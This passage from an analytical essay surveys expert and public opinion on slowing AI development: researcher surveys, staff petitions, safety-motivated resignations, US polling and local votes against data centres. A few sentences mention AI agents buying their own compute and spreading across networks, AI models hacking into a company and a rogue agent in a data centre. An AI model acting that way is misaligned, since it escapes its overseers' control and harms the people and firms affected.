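The most quoted result is that only 3% of researchers named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the attention that such risks get, but it is a weaker one than it looks. Another 4% named alignment and control, which is much the same fear in milder language, and together the two groups are about as large as the 7% who named jobs. No worry dominated, and only 11% named the most common one, malicious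 use. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry more about misinformation, because it is already happening.

When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, the median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares these answers with those of people arriving at a Harvard event on the subject, whose mean estimate in 2026 was 50.5%. Part of that gap may come from differences in wording and date, but much of it is probably self-selection, since people who are worried about extinction are more likely to attend such an event.

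Estimates like these also depend heavily on the question asked. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median was 5% for extinction from AI in general but 10% for extinction through loss of control, as Fortune (2026) reported. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure shouldn't be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain the discrepancy, but it still suggests that nobody should rely heavily on the exact numbers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Another researcher, who had ignored the invitation, suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard.

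### Experts and the public

Researchers see much more good in AI than the public does. The table compares three sets of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers worldwide with respondents to a 2023 British government survey, so their comparison is only approximate. They also describe Bao and colleagues' study of 2,352 AI scientists and a Pew Research Center study that put the same questions to 1,013 American experts and to the public.

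| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 9% | 28% |
| AI brings both high risks and high benefits (Bao and colleagues) | 41% | 21% |
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years (Pew) | 56% | 17% |

Researchers and the public disagree less about harm. Researchers and the British public picked the same three leading dangers (disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime), and Pew found that experts and the public both wanted more regulation. Expert opposition therefore looks different from public opposition. A typical worried researcher thinks AI could do enormous good and wants people to develop it more carefully, which is a reason to support pacing or pausing development but not to give up general AI forever.

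### Studies of people who work on risk

Smaller studies of specialists find more alarm. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. That could be because company staff see unreleased models, or because people who expect explosive growth go to work where they think it will happen.

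A larger study used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's responses and can then revise their own. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that the 272 participants rated AI a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology. MIT Sloan reports that they put catastrophic risks far above the levels people usually tolerate. The researchers had recruited experts on AI risk, who know the subject best, but few of whom would have chosen it if they thought the risks were small.

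Funding raises a different problem. In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reported that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership. This may be important because one would expect former officials and retired officers to put the race with China first. But the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Funding doesn't change respondents' opinions, but it can influence which questions are asked and which results are publicized. Critics have made the same complaint about AI Impacts' surveys because the group focuses on existential risk.

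Experts are also split on how long a halt would be practical. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, 54% expected dozens of countries and other groups to be able to develop frontier AI by 2035, while 46% expected only a few. If the majority is right, controls on chips will get much harder to enforce within a decade.

### From an outsiders' letter to a staff petition

Open letters are useful for tracking how both the objectors and their requests have changed, but they can't show what share of the field agrees with them.

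In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that over 1,000 experts had signed by May, including Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computer science's highest prize for his work on deep learning. The letter eventually collected more than 30,000 signatures, but no frontier developer paused. More than 800 public figures signed the institute's October 2025 statement against superintelligence at its launch, including Bengio, his fellow prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. They formed a broad coalition, but most of them have no special knowledge of AI.

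*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition from inside AI companies, asks the US government to support international work "to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". It leaves open whether anyone should use those tools, saying only that the world "may need the option to buy time".

The petition had 1,134 signatures on its first day, July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and 1,324 on August 2 (Willison, 2026). The later count equals about a quarter of the 5,000 researchers MIRI estimated the leading companies employed in 2025, though not every signatory is a researcher and the companies have grown. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who could slow their own companies more directly than any petition could. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, who also signed,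 wrote that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Most signatories probably risked little by signing, since they were publicly agreeing with their employers. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Without the companies' involvement, the wording might have been stronger and the list of signatories shorter. The petition is good evidence that fear of automated AI research is respectable inside these companies, but poor evidence that staff would accept a large loss to slow it down.

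Scientists outside the companies have since gone further. In October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 others called for an international AI regulator and for companies to publicly disclose AI security breaches, according to Nichols (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

### Researchers who left

Resigning over AI risk is harder to dismiss than signing a statement about it. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he gave up equity to leave while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Giving up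 that stake makes it hard to believe that he was talking about doom to make the company's products sound powerful, as critics often suspect AI companies of doing.

Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Coxon's claim that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. If he is right, the companies' official statements understate what their staff believe. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

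Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon, to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he says competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in early October after three and a half years. He objected to OpenAI releasing products and then fixing the problems that appear, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He thinks AI needs the rigour applied to nuclear plants, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's complaint is about how carefully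 OpenAI works, so a slower, stricter company might satisfy him.

These are only a few people among thousands. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier companies since 2023. Those who leave are probably more worried than those who stay, but those who stay have salaries, shares and friendships that make it uncomfortable to conclude that their work is dangerous.

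On October 8, in an open letter to researchers at the frontier companies, Bengio wrote that for years he had believed what he needed to believe in order to keep doing work he loved. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, rejects the argument that the United States, or any one company, has to build advanced AI first, because he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely. He also quotes Coxon on the "atmosphere of almost resignation" at work, where people accept that the race is happening and try to do their own part safely. These employees share the belief that the race is inevitable, although they could do something about it.

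Bengio has his own interest in staff leaving, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI and would like to hire the people he is addressing. He says Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work. He may still be right, but whether leaving helps depends a lot on the job. Somebody like Coxon makes a company's models more capable, and the company loses that work when they leave. If a safety researcher leaves, the company may go just as fast with fewer people checking the results. Bengio grants that staff who stay have access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

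One researcher leaving rarely slows a company much. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to walk out only if a trigger condition is met. The condition would cover several companies, perhaps including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. This resembles the stag hunt in game theory, because each person takes the risk only when enough others do. The author acknowledges that Chinese researchers may be much less free to join.

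### Why critics of AI don't join forces

Coxon, Hubinger and Bengio fear losing control of AI, as does Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball has described AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Even in this group, many people have given up on preventing general AI and want to delay it instead. The AI Futures Project, for instance, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

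Other critics care more about what AI companies are already doing, such as taking people's work as training data, automating discrimination, using huge amounts of energy and concentrating power. Many of them attacked the 2023 letter calling for a pause. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that they accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors and of ignoring humanitarian and environmental harms. Also in 2023, company executives signed a separate statement comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Critics pointed out that these executives had the power to pause but hadn't done so.

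Part of the disagreement is about whether general AI is coming. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 10% of the researchers who thought it wasn't inevitable named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who thought it was. People who see superintelligence as a sales pitch tend to hear warnings about it as marketing too. The two groups also want different laws. A ban on AI above some level of capability would leave today's hiring software and image generators on sale, and a rule against biased hiring software wouldn't stop a large training run.

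In an interview with Lovely, Bengio called the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one, and the survey offers some support for his view. Researchers who thought general AI was inevitable were also more likely to name privacy as their main worry, so one concern doesn't seem to displace the other. Some policies would serve both groups. Two-thirds of the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, and nearly half of the academics wanted companies to get explicit permission before training on anyone's text or images. A law requiring such permission would probably slow frontier training more than most safety laws now in force. Distrust is the harder obstacle, and a petition that OpenAI helped to word is unlikely to reduce it.

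### Doubters and opponents of a slowdown

Some experts criticise AI companies without expecting superintelligence soon. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that slow adaptation by people and organisations will limit its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, because AI does far better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

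Past false alarms support the sceptics' case. Newport, responding to Coxon's resignation, recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. But some of the sceptics' evidence is dated. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general AI, but the survey was taken before AI began to do a large share of AI research.

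Doubts that superintelligence is near weaken the case for an expensive halt, but also the case for racing, which depends on the winner gaining a decisive advantage.

Some people think slowing AI development is itself dangerous. On the day the staff petition came out, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected that preaching doom and centralising control was more dangerous, although his own chief scientist had signed it. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that other critics saw the petition as an attempt by leading companies to change the rules through regulation. That summer, supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, published a rival letter defending the tradition of building on other people's technology. They have a practical reason to resist a halt, because a treaty to keep dangerous models from spreading would have to restrict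 what developers could release.

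## What opinion polls show about public opposition

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, but only a minority choose stopping when a pollster offers both options. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30, 47% preferred slowing down, while 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. That 30% chose a conditional pause rather than permanent prevention. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference for slowing over stopping earlier that month.

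### The polls of autumn 2026

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the speed was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

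Many people also fear a catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", but "could potentially" is a low bar, and only 38% were very concerned. In a poll for Politico, the London company Public First asked 2,064 American adults how large the risk was. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. So more than a third saw at least a significant risk, about the same share as were very concerned in the Quinnipiac poll.

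Two polls came closer to asking about a ban. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, found that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) also reports that 61% thought people would have little or no control over such AI. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal, and Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds agreed with it.

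| Subject | Poll, September 2026 | What the pollster asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Quinnipiac | A potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned, 25% not |
| Concern | Public First | The risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Speed | AP-NORC | How fast AI is developing | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Regulation | Quinnipiac | Independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
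| Slowing or pausing | Quinnipiac | Four options for the pace of development | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| Pause | Public First | Pausing because AI is "good enough", or continuing for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Pause and ban | Data for Progress | The Sanders–Casar proposal | Over two-thirds agree |
| Ban | Bryson Gillette | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

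None of the questions in the table is about general AI. Somebody who opposes a machine smarter than humans at nearly everything might accept one that only matches them. People who oppose companies building superintelligence may also not want a law against it, or may prefer that a government build it.

### How the choices shape the answer

Support for a halt varies from 30% to more than two-thirds in polls taken within three weeks of each other. Opinion probably didn't change that much so quickly, so most of the difference must come from the questions and the samples.

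Quinnipiac let people choose slowing down instead of stopping, while Public First made them choose between a pause and continued development. If the two samples held the same views, 18 of the 47 percentage points that went to "slow down" in the Quinnipiac poll would have gone to "pause" in the Public First poll. These people would accept a pause if it were the only way to slow AI, but it isn't their first choice.

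Data for Progress got a higher figure by asking about the proposal's pause and its ban on superintelligence together. A voter who likes the pause but dislikes the ban had to accept or reject both. The result is evidence that the proposal as a whole is popular, but it doesn't show how many people would support the ban alone.

Groups that want stricter rules fund many AI polls. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). An off switch seems to have no drawbacks, so respondents had little reason to oppose one. Before asking about government testing of new models, the institute told voters that the tests would check whether the models could help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses" (AI Policy Institute,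 2026). This wording prompted voters to connect AI with nuclear attacks before they answered, even if they had not done so before.

The campaign group Demand Progress used a similar approach in its September 2025 poll, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*. It asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance" to develop weapons of mass destruction or blackmail users. Despite those examples, only 63% said yes, while 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

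Independent polling also finds public support for regulation. Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found 86% support for independent safety standards, even though its question mentioned that they might slow development. Sponsorship matters more for questions about a pause or a ban, where answers vary so much. Bryson Gillette is a communications firm, not a campaign group, but it benefits when its research makes headlines, and its 58% figure would be more convincing if an independent pollster replicated it.

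Few of these questions mention a cost to the respondent, and a Politico poll from early 2026 suggests that mentioning one could lower support. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. A halt would have costs too. If a pollster mentioned a 10% fall in retirement savings, support for a pause would probably drop, though nobody can tell from these figures by how much.

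### What happens when the question mentions China

It is unclear whether the fear of losing to China changes people's minds about a pause. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development of AI to manage its risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But "careful" is an appealing word, and voters could choose that option without believing that America would fall behind. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly less than half of adults said competing with China was a very or extremely important aim for AI policy, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control.

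Another result on China is hard to interpret because the question was ambiguous. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,330 adults what impact AI would have on "U.S. competition with China". Only 5% expected a positive impact, 43% expected a negative one and 30% were unsure. Some people may have meant that America would lose, and others that the rivalry would become more hostile. The figures don't distinguish between these views, which have opposite implications for a pause.

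A pollster could measure the effect of mentioning China by asking two random halves of a sample the same question and including the China argument in only one version. Clearer Thinking ran a similar experiment, using random groups of 200 and 203 people to compare short and long descriptions of 16 concerns about AI. With groups that small, the difference between the groups' answers to a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so an experiment on China would need many more people to detect a modest effect.

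### Who is most opposed

Democrats are more opposed to fast AI development than Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In Public First's poll, 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 supported a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

Democrats and Republicans differ more about regulation than about whether AI will do harm. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. But 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. Many Republicans seem to worry about AI but doubt that government is the solution.

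The partisan gap may be growing. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 people in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarised issue. In late May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). That 5-point gap compares with 22 points in the AP-NORC poll four months later. The two pollsters use different methods, which may explain some of the change. But Trump may also have widened the gap when he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax in mid-September, since voters often follow their party's leader on subjects they don't know well. A week after his remark, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

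Polls differ on which age group is most opposed. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2026, 59% of Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the highest share of any age group, followed by 55% of adults under 30 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). But in the Annenberg survey, only 30% of the oldest group expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 47% of the youngest. Perhaps older people feel uneasy about using AI themselves but expect the country to cope, while young people also have careers to worry about.

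People who use AI a lot are less pessimistic about it. The Annenberg survey found that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. People who dislike AI have a reason to avoid it, so this doesn't show that using AI makes people like it. Frequent users were nearly as keen on regulation, with 63% saying that the government had done too little, compared with 71% of non-users, so wider use of chatbots may not reduce demand for regulation much. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use has risen substantially since 2024 and that roughly one in four adults now uses one every day, yet most people still think AI is advancing too quickly.

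Women were more likely than men to prefer careful development in the Fox News poll. The evidence on class is mixed. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat and higher-income ones as a benefit. But concern about AI's effect on the environment rises with education. In a survey by EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, 45% of college graduates were very or extremely concerned about it, compared with 25% of people who hadn't finished high school (*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*). Campaigns about jobs would therefore appeal to rather different people than campaigns about pollution.

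### From 2023 to the summer of 2026

American concern about AI jumped in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and has changed little overall since. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in 2026, despite large changes within that total.

| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
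| Ages 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| All adults | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Concern among young adults rose by 13 points in three years, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years. Worry about jobs is a likely reason. McClain and Park report that 73% of adults under 30 now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

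Other measures of concern rose before the summer's accidents. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, according to the trend tables from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

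AI models then hacked into a company, staff at the leading developers petitioned for a way to slow down, and Coxon resigned. When Quinnipiac polled people again in September, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. These events had hardly changed the answer, perhaps because a rogue agent in a data centre has little to do with how people use AI at home or at work.

Views on speed don't show a clear rise either. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. If we leave them out, Pew's figure becomes

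63 ÷ (63 + 19 + 2) = 75%

while AP-NORC's stays at about 65%. Neither comparison is safe, because the two organisations asked in different ways, but it would be wrong to read either pair of figures as proof that the summer turned people against fast development.

Fear of extinction has risen more clearly, though mostly on the left. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults in November 2023 how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 43% were very or somewhat concerned, with liberals and conservatives about equally worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026, concern had reached 61% among liberals but was still 44% among conservatives. Some of the increase came before the summer, since YouGov (2025) had already found more worry about extinction than in March 2025. Still, the warnings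 of 2026 probably made some people more afraid of a catastrophe without changing what they think of AI in general.

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, the scenario behind the calls for a halt. A ban on superintelligence would do little about people misusing today's models.

### Other countries

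Americans are unusually worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of adults in both the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the highest share among the countries surveyed. The median was 34%, and in South Korea, which has one of the world's most advanced technology industries, it was 16%. The survey did not include China.

A 2024 survey by the research company Ipsos found that 83% of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. A gap this large is unlikely to be an accident, but Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban and educated than the population, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Someone can also like a translation app and still fear superintelligence, so these figures are a poor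 guide to what Chinese people would think of a joint pause. At most, they suggest that China's leaders face less public pressure to slow down than American politicians do.

Britons, like Americans, have become more worried about AI. YouGov (2023) found a 10-point rise in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival, after researchers and company leaders warned of extinction. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry rose again in September 2026, after the new warnings.

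### How much AI matters to voters

A politician needs to know how many people would change their vote over AI, which a majority in a poll doesn't show. If 1,000 voters divided as in the AP-NORC poll, 640 would think AI is developing too fast and 80 would think it is too slow. If 2% of the first group and 20% of the second would switch candidates over the issue, a candidate who backed slowing AI down would gain about 13 votes and lose 16. The switching rates are invented, but they show how a candidate could lose an election by backing a policy with eight times as many supporters as opponents.

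AP-NORC asked people how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. The answers show which parts of AI policy matter to them, but not how much AI matters to them compared with prices, health care or immigration. Mousicos suggests that fears about superintelligence could sway the midterms, but the 58% who oppose building it include people who would never choose a candidate for that reason.

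Opinions about AI are also only moderately settled. The Annenberg researchers asked 1,241 people about AI's impact on the country twice, about four months apart. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of the inconsistency is noise, but a campaign or an accident could probably still change many minds.

Voters who care about AI may not know whom to support. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that most Americans wanted strict regulation but still believed somebody would develop superhuman AI. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, told the Associated Press that AI is "going to evolve" and that he couldn't do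 anything to control it.

Between the spring and summer of 2026, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% in the Annenberg surveys, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Over the same four months, their views on regulation and on AI's impact on the country did not change significantly. Even frequent AI users opposed the data centres by 60% to 17%. In the Politico poll, 29% of people chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, while 21% chose losing jobs.

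## Where the public has acted against AI

On November 3, 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided with the opponents in 40. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan to require reviews of certain developments, including data centres. None of the measures was about general AI, but the results could affect where companies put the computers that train it.

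### What voters refused

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters passed 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Nine of these 40 results have no legal force, but others could stop very large projects. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters gave themselves a veto over any development costing more than $450 million on one industrial site. According to the election reference site Ballotpedia, the city council had been considering an $8 billion, 800-megawatt data centre there.

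Ohio held 21 of the votes, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), and several of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, notes that many developers building for AI want larger sites. Twenty-five megawatts can run about 35,000 H100 chips, not counting cooling. A training run that takes five weeks on 100,000 chips would take about 14 weeks on 35,000, so the limit would hinder frontier training but not make it impossible.

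Voters told reporters they worried about water, electricity, noise and the amount of land data centres take up. Plans to power a site with natural gas, which adds air pollution, tend to provoke more opposition. Some of the anger was about fairness. A Texas organiser quoted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) said rural voters saw officials close their schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

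Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local votes, and the margins were large. Limits passed with more than 70% of the vote in several Ohio towns, and all six local votes earlier in the year had gone the same way. These results don't show that 98% of American towns would refuse a data centre, because a town that welcomes one has little reason to hold a vote.

### How much construction has stopped

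Several groups track data center projects that run into local opposition, and their totals differ a lot. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports the largest, at least $260 billion of cancelled investment by the end of September. Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts delays as well as cancellations, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports its second-quarter figures. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a much lower count of cancellations from another tracker, Relae.

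| Source | Period in 2026 | Projects | Value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| TechSpot | April–June | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap | July–September | Not stated | $130 billion | Cancelled |
| McLaren | July–September | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled |

Heatmap thinks its total is too low, since developers disclose the cost of only about 60% of projects. It also found that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition this year. The big technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. The cancelled projects are worth almost a third of that, although their developers would have spent the money over several years.

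Nobody seems to have a good figure for the computing capacity lost, and it is hard to estimate from the dollar totals. The Janesville project would have cost $10 billion per gigawatt. Another Wisconsin campus, planned for OpenAI and Oracle, was to cost $15 billion and use 3.5 gigawatts, or about $4 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, $260 billion would pay for 26 to 61 gigawatts. But if the announced sums include the chips, which can bring the cost to roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, the same amount would pay for only about 5 gigawatts.

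EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* cites an estimate that 10 to 15 gigawatts of the data center capacity due in 2027 is at risk of delay. It doesn't say who made the estimate or how much of the risk comes from local opposition. It also reports that most projects due in 2027 are already progressing, so refusals made now would mainly affect projects due in 2028 or later.

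### When a refusal only moves the building

In a hypothetical case, developers want to build 20 gigawatts a year and have proposed sites for 40. If communities refuse a quarter of the sites, developers still have sites for 30 gigawatts, so they lose some time and money but no capacity. Once communities refuse more than half, every further refusal reduces what the country builds. If they refuse three-quarters, developers can build only 10 gigawatts. Hundreds of local victories could therefore have almost no national effect, while the next hundred could have a large one.

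A spare site is useful only if it has electricity. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, estimates that American data centres could be 32 gigawatts short of power by 2028, according to EconoTimes. A refusal therefore causes a longer delay when the site already has a good grid connection, because its replacement may have to wait years for one. The shortage also means that some of the projects residents defeated would never have got enough electricity, so the trackers probably overstate the effect of local opposition.

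Refusals are most likely to have a cumulative effect when a whole state joins in. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said in November 2025 that he wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development". By August 2026 he had paused new data centre connections to the state grid, and in September he paused approval of their environmental permits until two agencies finished an audit (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). About 300 large projects could face delays, though many others fall outside the grid pause (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*).

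Abbott then lost his election to Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Georgia's next governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, also wants a pause. Texas and Georgia are among the five states with the most data centres, so pauses there would be much harder to avoid than a ban in Maine. Maine's legislature came within one vote of passing such a ban early in 2026. Some leading House Democrats now want a national moratorium. Their party will control Congress from January, but President Trump could veto the moratorium.

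Even a national shortage of computing power might not delay AI for long. Suppose that refusals leave developers with 10% less of it in 2028 than they would otherwise have had. If training methods improve threefold a year, the time needed to make up the difference is

ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.1 years

or about five weeks. A 25% shortage would cost about three months, and a 50% shortage between seven and eight. The real delay could be longer, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. It could also be shorter, since companies could take chips away from their customers and use them for training, or build abroad. Five weeks is tiny compared with the years of slowdown that Lifland wants, but it may be more than Anthropic's postponed training run achieved.

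### Whether AI decided any race

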